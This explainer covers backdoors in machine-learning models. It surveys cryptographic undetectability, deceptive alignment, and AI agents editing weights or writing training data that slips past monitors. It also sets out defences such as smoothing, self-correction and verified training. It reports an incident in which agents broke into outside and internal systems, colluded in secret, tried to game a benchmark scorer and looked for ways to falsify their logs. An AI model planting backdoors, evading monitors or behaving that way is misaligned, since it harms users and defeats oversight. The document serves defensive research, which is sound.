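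A developer who uses sealed storage also has to plan for losing access by accident. If only one chip can produce the key and that chip fails, the sealed weights can't be decrypted. A backup encrypted under a different key solves this, and the developer can divide that key among several people so that no single insider can use it.

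## Could an AI system or an insider do this today?

An AI system or an insider who can write to a model's weights can already plant a backdoor in it. In November 2026, researchers reported that AI agents had done this to several image-reading models for less than $30 each. But these were ordinary backdoors, with no cryptographic proof that an auditor would miss them.

### What the planter has to control

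The cryptographic results assume that the planter controls the random numbers used in training, the stored weights, or how the developer packages a model for release. The table shows what kind of control each backdoor needs and how each planter might get it.

| What the planter controls | Backdoors that need it | Outside supplier | Insider | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers used in training | White-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues; deep-network backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues | Has control if it trains the model | Needs access to the training code or the random number generator | Needs the same access as an insider |
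| Stored weights | Signature backdoor; backdoors hidden under added noise | Has control until delivery | Needs permission to change the files | Has edited weights in experiments where researchers supplied the files |
| Packaging for release | Obfuscated models of Kalavasis and colleagues | Has control, but the buyer can refuse the model | Needs colleagues to accept an obfuscated model | Needs the developer to accept an obfuscated model |

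Snoogle, the outside supplier in the loan example, could have all three kinds of control. The bank would also have no earlier copy of the model to restore, but it could refuse an obfuscated model, retrain the one it received, or buy from another company.

An insider usually controls only part of a model's development, because a developer can give different people responsibility for the training code, the stored weights and the release. The developer also has its own checkpoints, but an insider could tamper with a training run at the start, before any clean checkpoint exists. An insider may also know which tests the developer runs.

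An AI system that helps build models has whatever permissions its developer gives it, so its position is much like an insider's. *TrojanMaxxing*, the study of image-reading models, lists insiders and intruders as possible attackers, along with people who edit a public model and upload it under a similar name.

Kaneko's theorem shows that someone who can only contribute training data is in a weaker position, but they can still do harm. *Lazare, veni foras* cites work by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which poisoned data from the first stage of training gave AI agents a backdoor for running commands. The backdoor survived later training on clean data.

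### Who would keep the key?

To exploit a cryptographic backdoor once it is planted, somebody must keep the backdoor key, use it to make triggers, and get those triggers to the model. Snoogle could store the key in its office and sell altered loan applications for years. An insider could take the key when they left the company, and would then need only ordinary access to the model.

It is less clear how an AI system would fill this role. The theorems don't rule it out, but they don't cover how the system would keep a key from one session to the next. A language model normally remembers earlier sessions only if the software around it saves something, and a developer who controls that software can read what it saves. The triggers must also arrive as inputs, which the developer may record.

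An AI system that put a signature backdoor in its successor could not rely on the successor to make the trigger, because the successor would contain only the verification key, which is enough to recognise a trigger but not to create one.

### Deceptive alignment

A model that can work out for itself when to behave differently does not need a keyholder. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "deceptive alignment" for the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training because it recognises that it is in training, then behaves badly when it sees signs that training is over.

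*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, 2024) compares a deceptively aligned model to a backdoored one. In this analogy, a reliably cooperative model corresponds to the clean original, and a sign that training has ended corresponds to the trigger. Unlike a backdoor, though, the deceptive behaviour would arise from ordinary training without anyone planting it.

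ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why such behaviour would have to be rare in training. If it appeared often, training would correct it. The expected number of appearances is

(share of training examples that set it off) × (number of training examples)

Suppose a model trains on a trillion examples. A behaviour triggered by one example in a million would appear about a million times, so training would have many chances to remove it. If only one example in 100 trillion triggered it, it would probably never appear.

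Christiano and colleagues also proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected efficiently even while a trigger is activating them. Their construction changes a program's answer on a single input and uses indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to hide the change. Nothing in gradient descent requires an elaborate cryptographic program, and they think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precise change.

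They find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense. Researchers already struggle to work out how ordinary networks reach their answers, so bad behaviour could stay hidden simply because the network is hard to understand. No one has proved that this kind of obfuscation works, and better interpretability tools might overcome it. In the meantime, an auditor might fail to find the behaviour.

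A developer can also examine the training data and record how the weights change during training, which the auditor in the proof cannot do. In the proof, the attacker builds the altered program with a secret key, and anyone who saw that key could easily identify the trigger. ARC suggests that a record of training might help in a similar way, even if the finished weights are unreadable. This is a direction for research rather than a working defence, because a training record contains no single secret that would reveal the trigger.

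Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the analogy. Their positive results assume a random trigger, whereas a deceptively aligned model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. Defences that work against random triggers may therefore fail against such a model.

Deceptive alignment would also weaken one of the strongest remedies for a planted backdoor, which is to train a new model from scratch with clean data and code. ARC points out that if ordinary training caused the problem, retraining could cause it again.

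### AI agents that edit weights

The evidence that AI systems can plant backdoors comes from a technique called weight-space programming, in which an AI agent reads another model's weights, works out what some of them do and edits them without training the model. Researchers first used the technique to improve models.

*TrojanMaxxing* applied it to five vision-language models. Three screen images for harmful content, and the agents edited these to rate any image with a faint added pattern as safe. The other two answer questions about documents, and the agents edited them to give a fixed wrong answer. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The table gives two figures for any model that agents on both Claude models edited.

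| Edited model | Task | Triggers that worked | Weights changed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Screening images | 93–98% | 23,757 | $23 |
| QwenGuard | Screening images | At least 98% | 712,463 and 859,668 | $15 and $19 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Screening images | At least 98% | 632,831 and 13,829 | $10 and $29 |
| PaliGemma | Reading documents | 100% | 404,113 | $10 |
| Qwen2-VL | Reading documents | 78–100% | 57,447 | $21 |

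The edits changed between 0.0003% and 0.023% of a model's weights. Scores on ordinary images changed by at most 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale, so a buyer who ran only standard benchmarks would have seen almost no difference. The completed runs on the image-screening models took about 1 to 2.5 hours.

Most of the failures involved tall, narrow images. When Qwen2-VL read shop receipts, the trigger always worked on receipts whose height was less than 1.5 times their width, but it worked on only 55% of those whose height was two to three times their width. Even when the trigger failed, the model gave a garbled version of the planted answer instead of the right one.

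The researchers gave the agents the goal, the weights, sample images, editing tools, a general working method and a server that scored each attempt. The results therefore show that an agent can do the technical work with this much help, but not that it would choose to do it or could get the weights on its own. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the eight runs.

The edits also left traces that an AI auditor used to identify every tampered model. Compressing the weights often exposed the tampering. For example, after one common form of compression, the edited QwenGuard gave unusable answers to almost all ordinary images, while the original model still worked. But compression is not a dependable test, because one edited version of ShieldGemma 2 kept both its backdoor and its normal behaviour.

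*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) gave five AI systems less help. Each system received a model's weights and a description of the backdoor, but it had no task data and could not run the model or get feedback on its edits. The systems tried to edit three small models: one that reads handwritten digits, one that classifies pictures, and a language model with half a billion weights that sorts news articles by topic.

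All five succeeded with the digit reader, where GPT-6 Astra needed to change only six numbers. GPT-6 Astra was the only one to succeed with all three models, and its triggers worked every time. In one version of the news model, it changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the total, and accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%. Planting the same backdoor by training on poisoned data changed more than 99% of the weights and lowered accuracy to 94.02%.

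These backdoors had no cryptographic protection. The trigger for the news model was a single fixed word, so anyone who saw it could copy it, and an auditor who happened to test that word would find the backdoor. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can already write to the weights and do not examine how they would get that access.

People and AI systems can also work together on such attacks. According to Wang and colleagues, a coding agent helped researchers discover the main idea for the few-neuron backdoor described in *Lazare, veni foras*.

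### Training data that passes a safety screen

An AI system that prepares training data could influence a model without editing its weights directly. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They asked a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned and would also pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts.

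The test builds on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of examples makes it behave badly in many other situations. In earlier work, even examples that looked harmless individually could have this effect, so a monitor that judges each example separately may miss the danger.

The researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided. An outsider could not normally practise against a developer's monitor, but an insider or an AI system working for the developer might be able to. Anthropic also has other defences, and Balcells Obeso and colleagues never deployed the misaligned models. They intend such examples to help developers test and improve their monitors.

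Passing one monitor is much weaker than cryptographic undetectability, which requires passing every efficient test. A better monitor might catch the same data. Also, the study's goal was general misalignment rather than a backdoor with a secret trigger, so testing the finished model's behaviour might reveal the problem.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym when the agents gained access to computer systems it had not meant them to reach. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and into some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

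METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others.

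According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also altered a private code repository, but the change never reached a released product.

In OpenAI's own systems, agents replaced the stored copy of a trusted software package with one they controlled. This resembles a supply-chain attack on a model, in which a user loads a tampered file that appears to come from a trusted source. OpenAI found no evidence that any other task had run the replacement.

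On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI says they also obtained authentication tokens for several of its cloud services, including the one that stores passwords and other secrets, and created public connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

Some of the agents that day ran on a different model from those in the earlier attacks. They found a signing key that the earlier activity had left in a shared store, and used it to give themselves new administrator credentials. AI agents can therefore pass a secret from one run to another, as a planter would have to do with a backdoor key. But this key was for a server, not a backdoor, and anyone could read that part of the store without logging in.

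The agents did not use cryptography to hide a change in a model. The actions OpenAI describes involved servers, login credentials and software packages, not model weights. The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent and never intended to release it, and the GPT-5.6 agents were running with reduced safeguards.

The activity against OpenAI's systems began on 9 July, ten days before the alert that prompted OpenAI to respond. After the alert, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. METR also reports that agents looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions, so a developer investigating such an incident should not rely on those records alone.

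### Secret loyalties and insider access

An insider might want a model to serve them in general, not just respond to particular triggers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar call this a secret loyalty in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They warn that a company leader or official could have AI systems built to secretly advance one person's interests while appearing to serve everyone. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to later models they help build.

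A secretly loyal model might not need a backdoor key. Like a deceptively aligned model, it might recognise from the situation when to act. The insider would then not have to supply triggers, but the model would need enough judgement to avoid revealing its loyalty during tests. The cryptographic theorems do not cover this case, because they concern precise changes to a model's answers and not a general goal.

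Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and tightening security inside AI companies. Senior staff are a particular problem because they may be able to change the rules or tell others to make an exception.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that access to the weights of its most capable models required approval from two people, a measure intended mainly to prevent theft. Preventing tampering also requires controlling who can change the training code, the data and the stored copies of the weights, since an insider could use any of these to alter a model without downloading its weights.

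### Reasons for concern and doubt

The main reason for concern is that someone planting a backdoor may not need cryptography. The backdoor only has to get past the checks a developer or buyer carries out, and many buyers may check little more than benchmark scores. AI agents that can edit weights also reduce the expertise an insider needs. Someone with access to a model's files but little knowledge of neural networks could ask an agent to do the technical work.

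Auditors can use the same technology, and so far it has worked well for them. However, the agents' instructions, as described in *TrojanMaxxing*, included preserving each model's ordinary behaviour but not making the edits hard to find in the weights. The auditor got a perfect score, but might do worse against a planter who had tried to do both.

The edited models were also small, with at most 4.3 billion weights, and each performed a fairly narrow task. Making a leading language model pursue a complicated hidden goal would be much harder than making an image filter output "safe", and the experiments don't show whether an agent could do it.

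Greater skill alone would not make such a backdoor provably undetectable. No white-box theorem covers language models with ordinary trained weights, so even an expert has no published construction to copy. Obfuscation would require an impossible amount of computation, no matter who tried it. AI systems have begun to produce new results in cryptography, such as the quantum algorithm that Claude models found for lattice problems, so they might eventually help fill this gap in the theory. They might equally find an algorithm for exposing backdoors that now seem undetectable.

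## Can a backdoor be neutralised without being found?

An owner can stop a backdoor from working without finding it. In experiments, fine-tuning and overwriting sometimes disabled backdoors without revealing their triggers, but neither method is guaranteed to work. Theorists have looked for methods that can be proven to work.

Or Zamir, who worked on the 2022 backdoors, compared neutralising a backdoor without finding it to washing your hands (Quanta Magazine, 2023). You can't see germs, but washing removes any that are there and is harmless otherwise. Treating a model likewise doesn't require knowing whether it contains a backdoor, so the proofs of undetectability don't rule it out.

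The treated model must still be accurate, and the treatment must cost much less than training a new model. Otherwise the owner could simply throw the suspect model away.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

Randomised smoothing relies on triggers being very close to ordinary inputs. The owner makes many copies of an input x, adds random noise to each, and averages the model's outputs:

smoothed(x) = average of model(x + noise)

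Suppose Snoogle has hidden a signature in a loan application. Adding random noise to many copies of the application would spoil the signature in almost all of them, so the average of the model's answers would be close to its ordinary answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues analysed smoothing in their 2022 paper. If outputs range from −1 to 1, the noise has standard deviation σ, and x and x′ are a distance r apart, then

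|smoothed(x) − smoothed(x′)| ≤ 3.85 × r/σ

This holds for any model, even a malicious one. The owner also needs only an estimate of the average. About 1,060 noisy copies give an estimate within 0.1 of the exact value 99% of the time, whatever the size of the model.

The drawback is that averaging also blurs real differences between inputs. Suppose the right answer changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the d numbers in each input are spread evenly over some region. Smoothing then raises the average error by at most 2Lσ√d.

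Together, the two bounds guarantee very little for images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the right answers span the full range from −1 to 1, L must be at least 2/√d, so the bound on the extra error is at least 4σ. To keep that bound to at most 0.1, σ must be at most 0.025. The guarantee that a trigger cannot flip a fully confident answer then covers only triggers that move the image by less than about 0.0065. For comparison, changing one pixel by one brightness step moves the image by 0.0039.

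These are worst-case figures, and smoothing may do much better in practice. The protection does not depend on any assumption about the right answers, so the owner can safely try a larger σ and measure the accuracy on labelled data. Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter that suggest several ordinary networks would stay accurate.

For a classifier, the owner can take a vote instead of an average. Alam and Saalmann give a formula from the same three researchers for how far the input can move without changing the result:

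R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, a 99% majority gives a radius of 1.16, but a 60% majority gives 0.13.

Smoothing fails if the planter can use triggers larger than the noise or corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input. In the second case, the noisy copies get the wrong answer too, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changes because one neighbourhood is a tiny part of all possible inputs. The owner can't solve this by adding ever more noise, because a model smoothed too heavily gives every input the same answer.

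### Self-correction

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024; presented at STOC 2025) avoids this weakness by querying the model at random inputs from the whole range instead of nearby ones. The planter cannot corrupt the model's outputs on many of these inputs without making it noticeably inaccurate. The paper builds on work from the 1980s about programs that correct their own errors.

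Its introductory example is a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, which means that they wrap around after n − 1 like the hours on a clock. P gives a wrong answer for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and asks P for three results:

1. x + u
2. y − u
3. the sum of those two results

The u cancels out. For example, with n = 100, x = 37, y = 85 and u = 50, the first two results are 87 and 35. Their sum modulo 100 is 22, which is also the sum of 37 and 85 modulo 100.

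Each call to P has about a 15% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the chances of each error (the union bound), so an attempt fails at most 45% of the time. The user can repeat the attempt with new values of u and take a majority vote, without finding out which inputs P gets wrong. If each attempt is right exactly 55% of the time, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time after 101 attempts and less than 0.1% of the time after 1,001.

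This example depends on the errors being random. A planter could put them all in calculations that begin with 37, which make up only 1% of inputs when n is 100. The first call would then be wrong for every u, and voting would not help. The paper's constructions for machine-learning models avoid this by making each query, taken on its own, equally likely to land anywhere in the input space.

### When is a model repaired?

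Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require a defence to produce essentially the same result whether or not anyone tampered with the original model. A defence can't guarantee the right answer to every input, because even models without a backdoor make mistakes.

The defender first settles on an ideal distribution of clean models, such as the models that honest training would produce. This distribution can depend on the task but not on the suspect model. A repair method is secure if, for every suspect model that is accurate enough,

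distance(repaired model, ideal model) ≤ a negligible amount

The strictest version uses total variation distance, which makes the guarantee statistical. If the bank ran the method on an honest classifier and then on Snoogle's backdoored one, it would get essentially the same repaired model both times.

The definition also covers tampering that needs no trigger. In the paper's main example, a tax agency buys a model that flags suspicious returns, and the supplier has hidden a list of favoured people whose returns always pass. A secure repair would remove the list, because the supplier's choices can barely affect the result of the repair.

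The defender has to check that the suspect model is accurate, which takes only a modest number of labelled examples. The guarantee covers every model that passes this check, so the planter can't use the check to hide anything.

### Repairing a whole model

The strictest guarantee applies to tasks whose right answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. Suppose each input is a list of features, where +1 means yes and −1 means no. Any rule for such inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of features. For example, the rule "approve only if x₁ and x₂ are both yes" is

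f(x) = −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂

A function is τ-heavy if every weight in this sum is either zero or at least τ in size. The rule above is ½-heavy.

The defender repairs the model in three steps:

1. Query the suspect model with an algorithm that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989, which lists all the products with large weights.
2. Keep the list but discard the suspect model's weights.
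3. Estimate new weights from clean labelled examples.

The list is the same for every model that meets the accuracy requirement, because the requirement keeps each weight within τ/3 of its true value. With τ = ½, a product that belongs in the rule has a weight of at least ⅓ in the suspect model, and one that doesn't has at most ⅙. The planter can't move a product from one group to the other without making the model too inaccurate to qualify. The new weights come from clean data, so the planter can't influence them either.

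This class includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few features. For rules of degree log₂ n, where n is the number of features, the best-known method for learning from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps. With 1,000 features, that is roughly 10³⁰ steps. Repair takes polynomial time because the defender can query the suspect model on inputs of their choice.

However, the suspect model has to be extremely accurate. For yes-or-no answers, the theorem allows an error rate of at most (τ/12)², or about one input in 576 for the two-feature rule. For rules of degree log₂ n, τ can be as small as 2/n, so with 1,000 features the limit can be as low as one input in 36 million.

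### Repairing one answer at a time

A defender who only needs the correct answer for one input, x*, can sometimes get it without repairing the model. Suppose the correct answers are close to a linear function, such as a credit score that adds a fixed number of points for each unit of income. The defender picks a random line through x*, queries the model at two other points on it, and uses those two answers to estimate the answer at x*, assuming the function is linear. They repeat this with other random lines and take the median of the estimates, so that a few corrupted answers don't matter.

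This method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries it makes does not depend on the number of features. Learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about as many examples as there are features.

But it greatly magnifies small errors. Almost all of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its edge. In 1,000 dimensions, only about one random point in 10³⁰¹ is less than halfway out from the centre. If x* is at the centre, the two points on the line are therefore far from x* and close to each other, so a small error in either answer tilts the line a lot.

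With n features, the theorem allows errors to grow by a factor of 20n. If there are 1,000 features, the suspect model must be accurate to within 0.00005 points on most inputs for the score to be within one point. The planter can still control the answer within that one-point margin. A refined method prevents the planter from shifting the average answer, provided the noise in the true labels is not malicious, but the planter can still affect how much the answers vary.

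The same approach works for polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on each line, but errors grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d. For a quadratic function of 1,000 features, this factor is around 16 million, ignoring constants. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that this kind of growth is unavoidable in the related problem of recovering the true polynomial's value from queries alone.

For linear tasks, the saving may not matter much. A bank that wanted a linear credit-scoring model could easily train one itself instead of using Snoogle.

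### The assumptions are about the true answers

These theorems hold however the planter built the model. Their security guarantees assume that the task's true answers, which the planter does not control, are close to a function with the required structure. Real tasks may not meet this condition. The theorems also require inputs to be spread evenly over a known region, and loan applications are not, because incomes and ages cluster.

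Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because if the true answers had no pattern, a model's answers to random inputs would give no information about its answer to x*. The paper shows that repair would then take about as many examples as learning from scratch. More generally, no black-box method can beat relearning on every possible task.

Language tasks are not known to have the structure that the theorems require. The sum 37 + 85 is easy to work out from other sums, but nobody has a rule for working out whether one contract is enforceable from a model's answers about random other contracts. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful property of this type. For now, the theorems do not protect people who use large language models.

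### Flagging the trigger when it arrives

Instead of repairing a model, a defender could try to recognise triggers as they come in. The bank could then send a flagged application to a member of staff. Christiano and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ITCS conference in 2025, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f from an agreed family, and the probability distribution of the inputs.
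2. Chance picks a trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same family. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must decide which it is.

The defender sees the function's full description, and the attacker knows the defender's method. The defender can win half the time by guessing. A family of functions is "defendable" if some method lets the defender win with high probability against every attacker.

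The game is only interesting because the trigger, x*, is chosen at random after the attacker has committed to f. Suppose each function in a family returns "yes" on exactly one input. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, they could choose an f that returns "yes" only on x*, and an f* that returns "yes" only on some other random input. The attacker would then be removing an exception at x* instead of adding one. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with one random exception and an unrelated input, so they could only guess.

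When the function f is chosen before the backdoor is added, the attacker usually has to add an exception to f at the trigger input x*, and the defender can check whether a given input is that exception.

This condition doesn't fit Snoogle very well, because Snoogle makes triggers from whichever applications its customers bring rather than choosing them at random. A defence that wins the game might therefore fail against the signature backdoor.

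### Learning as a defence

If the defender has unlimited computing power, their best chance of winning depends almost entirely on ε and the family's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the family can assign every possible pattern of yes and no. For example, rules of the form "approve if income is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single applicant either answer but can't approve the poorer of two applicants and reject the richer.

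Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million, VC × ε is 0.001, and the constants in the proof give the defender at least a 98.5% chance. If the backdoor changes one input in a thousand, VC × ε is 1 and the proof guarantees nothing better than guessing.

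It may seem odd that a rarer backdoor is easier to catch. But a function that differs from a normal one on very few inputs has to be an unusual member of its family, and the defender can exploit this by comparing it with more typical functions. In the example with one changed input in a million, they would do the following:

1. Draw about 200,000 random inputs and label them with the suspect function. The chance that any of these inputs is among those the attacker changed is at most 20%.
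2. Use the labelled inputs to predict the answer for the input under suspicion.
3. Repeat with new samples, take a majority vote, and raise the alarm if it disagrees with the suspect function's own answer.

By this measure, even enormous networks are defendable in principle. A network's VC dimension might be in the trillions, but if a backdoor affects only one input in 2¹²⁸, VC × ε is still tiny. But the general prediction method takes exponential time.

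If a family is efficiently learnable, the defender can use the fast learning algorithm instead, and the whole defence runs in polynomial time. It can still require a lot of computation. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, the version in the proof trains more than 900 models and combines their outputs by vote. That might be feasible for a small loan classifier, but not for a leading language model.

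A family of functions can be easy to defend even if it can't be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues give an example made up of random-looking functions. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to the original function.

### Checking how a model reached its answer

Decision trees have a much faster defence. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives an answer when it reaches the end of a branch. The defender counts the questions asked and raises an alarm if there were too many.

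This works because a leaf reached after k questions covers only a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of inputs, assuming all inputs are equally likely. Suppose the trigger reaches its leaf after a questions in the original tree and b questions in the backdoored one. Every input that gives the same answers to all those questions reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of inputs. This fraction can't exceed ε, so

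a + b ≥ log₂(1/ε)

If the backdoor affects one input in a trillion, then a + b, the total number of questions a trigger needs in the original and backdoored trees, is at least about 40. If the original tree has 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of inputs need 20 or more questions in it. A trigger therefore almost always needs more than 20 questions in the backdoored tree. A defender who flags every input that needs at least 20 questions there will miss at most about 0.1% of triggers and wrongly flag at most about 0.1% of ordinary inputs.

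The check takes no longer than running the tree once and requires no training. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence "mechanistic" because it uses information about how the function computed an answer instead of comparing that answer with answers to other inputs. They think mechanistic defences might also work better against deceptive alignment, since a defence based on learning might repeat the process that caused the problem.

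So far there are few examples. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula, built from AND and OR gates, that an obvious check would miss. The check looks for gates that receive unusual combinations of inputs, but every gate in this formula regularly receives every combination. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes the backdoor's rare condition, so a defence might need to rewrite formulas before checking them. It is not known whether efficient defences exist for all shallow circuits.

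### Why general circuits cannot be defended

No efficient defence works for the family of all polynomial-size circuits, provided that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist.

In the proof, the original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its secret key. The backdoored version gives the opposite answer on x*. The argument uses an intermediate program that has the correct answer to x* written into it:

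original, obfuscated ≈ correct answer written in, obfuscated ≈ opposite answer written in, obfuscated

The left-hand step follows from iO because the two programs behave identically. In the right-hand step, the rewritten programs contain a restricted key that works on every input except x*. The correct answer to x* looks like a random bit to anyone who has only that key, so no efficient test can distinguish a program containing the correct answer from one containing its opposite.

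This theorem is about the whole family of circuits, so it doesn't show that a useful classifier is impossible to defend. The attacker chooses an original function that looks random, and both the original and the backdoored version must be obfuscated. Obfuscation is far too slow for real models. Kaneko also points out that the attacker chooses the function directly, unlike someone who can only poison training data.

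### How the two approaches differ

| | Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the true answers | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the input to defend | The attacker | Chance |
| True answers | May be noisy | Match a function in the family exactly |
| Defender's access to the model | Black-box | White-box |
| Clean labelled examples | Some methods use them | None |
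| Defender's aim | An answer that barely depends on any tampering | Recognising the trigger |

For a bank worried about Snoogle, the left-hand column makes more realistic assumptions about the attacker. Snoogle can't change which customers repay their loans, but it can choose which applications to alter. The other approach doesn't assume that the right answers follow a simple formula, but it works only when the attacker can't influence the trigger.

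### Tests on trained networks

The handwashing analogy depends on washing a clean model doing no harm, but treatments often reduce accuracy. *TARE* (2026) measures this loss by giving the same treatment to a backdoored network and an unpoisoned twin. One treatment it tests is fine-pruning, which deletes units that clean inputs rarely activate and then fine-tunes the network.

In the main CIFAR test, the defence had a reported accuracy loss of 2.51 percentage points. Removing the backdoor accounted for only 0.02 points of that loss, with an uncertainty range of −0.31 to 0.34. In a ResNet-18 test that varied only the amount of clean data the defender had, the reported loss fell to zero. An owner with plenty of clean data might therefore be able to apply the defence to every model as a precaution. But *TARE* also found that whether a defence removed a backdoor depended on the particular case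 as well as the method, so routine use would not guarantee a clean model.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies a method with stronger assumptions to AI systems that control mobile phone networks. The defender can't inspect or retrain the system, but can record its normal operation in a trusted test environment. The method assumes that normal readings vary only in certain directions and that triggers lie entirely outside them, so the defender can separate the two. It achieved 100% recovery with as few as eight clean readings, but may fail if a trigger violates this assumption by resembling normal variation.

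Alam and Saalmann also list as open questions how well such treatments can work in practice and whether smoothing and self-correction could be combined. Smoothing needs the right answers to change gradually from one input to the next, while self-correction needs a formula that links distant inputs. A combined method might therefore cover tasks that neither can handle alone.

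## Can the training process be verified so that nothing hidden gets in?

The proofs of undetectability apply to an auditor who examines only the finished model. An auditor who can also check how the developer made it has more evidence, because planting a backdoor requires a step that honest training would not include. If the auditor can verify every step, it matters less that nobody can interpret the weights.

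### Where the random numbers came from

An auditor has to confirm that the supplier ran the right algorithm on the right data, and also know how the supplier got its random numbers. The white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues come from tampered random numbers that look properly generated, so checking only the algorithm and data would miss the backdoors.

Random numbers also decide the order in which a model sees its training examples. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by reordering clean data.

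Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies:

- The verifier supplies the random numbers as part of the input.
- The trainer proves that it sampled them properly.
- Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together by "coin-flipping".

The bank's simplest choice is to send Snoogle the numbers. But a regulator might not trust the bank either, since the bank could plant its own backdoor. Generating the numbers jointly suits people who don't trust each other.

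### Flipping a coin with someone you don't trust

Suppose the bank and Snoogle need one random bit. The bank picks a bit b, Snoogle picks a bit s, and the result r is 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ. If the bank picks fairly and Snoogle's choice does not depend on b, then

Pr[r = 1] = Pr[b ≠ s] = ½

This holds even if Snoogle always picks 1. It also holds if Snoogle is honest and the other party is not, so one honest party is enough to make the result fair.

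The difficulty is timing. If the bank announces b first, Snoogle can choose whichever s gives the result it wants. Snoogle must therefore commit to its choice before it sees b, for example by sending

c = H(s, padding)

where H is a cryptographic hash function and the padding is a long random string. The bank then announces b, Snoogle reveals s and the padding, and the bank recomputes the hash. Snoogle cannot switch to the other bit, because it would have to find different padding that gives the same hash. The bank cannot work out s early, because the padding stops it from hashing both possible bits and comparing.

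Snoogle still learns the result first, so it could fake a crash to force a restart whenever it dislikes the outcome. One restart raises its chance of getting the bit it wants from 50% to 75%. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which deals with the random numbers a model uses when generating text, assumes a limited number of restarts that an auditor can check.

In practice, the two sides would do this for all 256 bits of a seed, and a public formula would expand the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. Restarting would then help Snoogle very little, since fixing just 40 of the bits would take about a trillion attempts. The bank can also recompute the starting weights itself, because doing so requires no training.

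### Cryptographic proofs of training

A trainer can prove that it carried out each training step correctly without revealing the data or the weights. It first commits to both, then shows that the numbers in each step satisfy the required equations.

Checking an answer can be much cheaper than recomputing it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. A verifier can pick a random list of numbers, r, and test whether

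A · (B · r) = C · r

If each table has 10,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion. With arithmetic modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes the check with probability at most 1/p. Proofs of training use a related method called sumcheck, which also works when the tables are hidden by cryptographic commitments.

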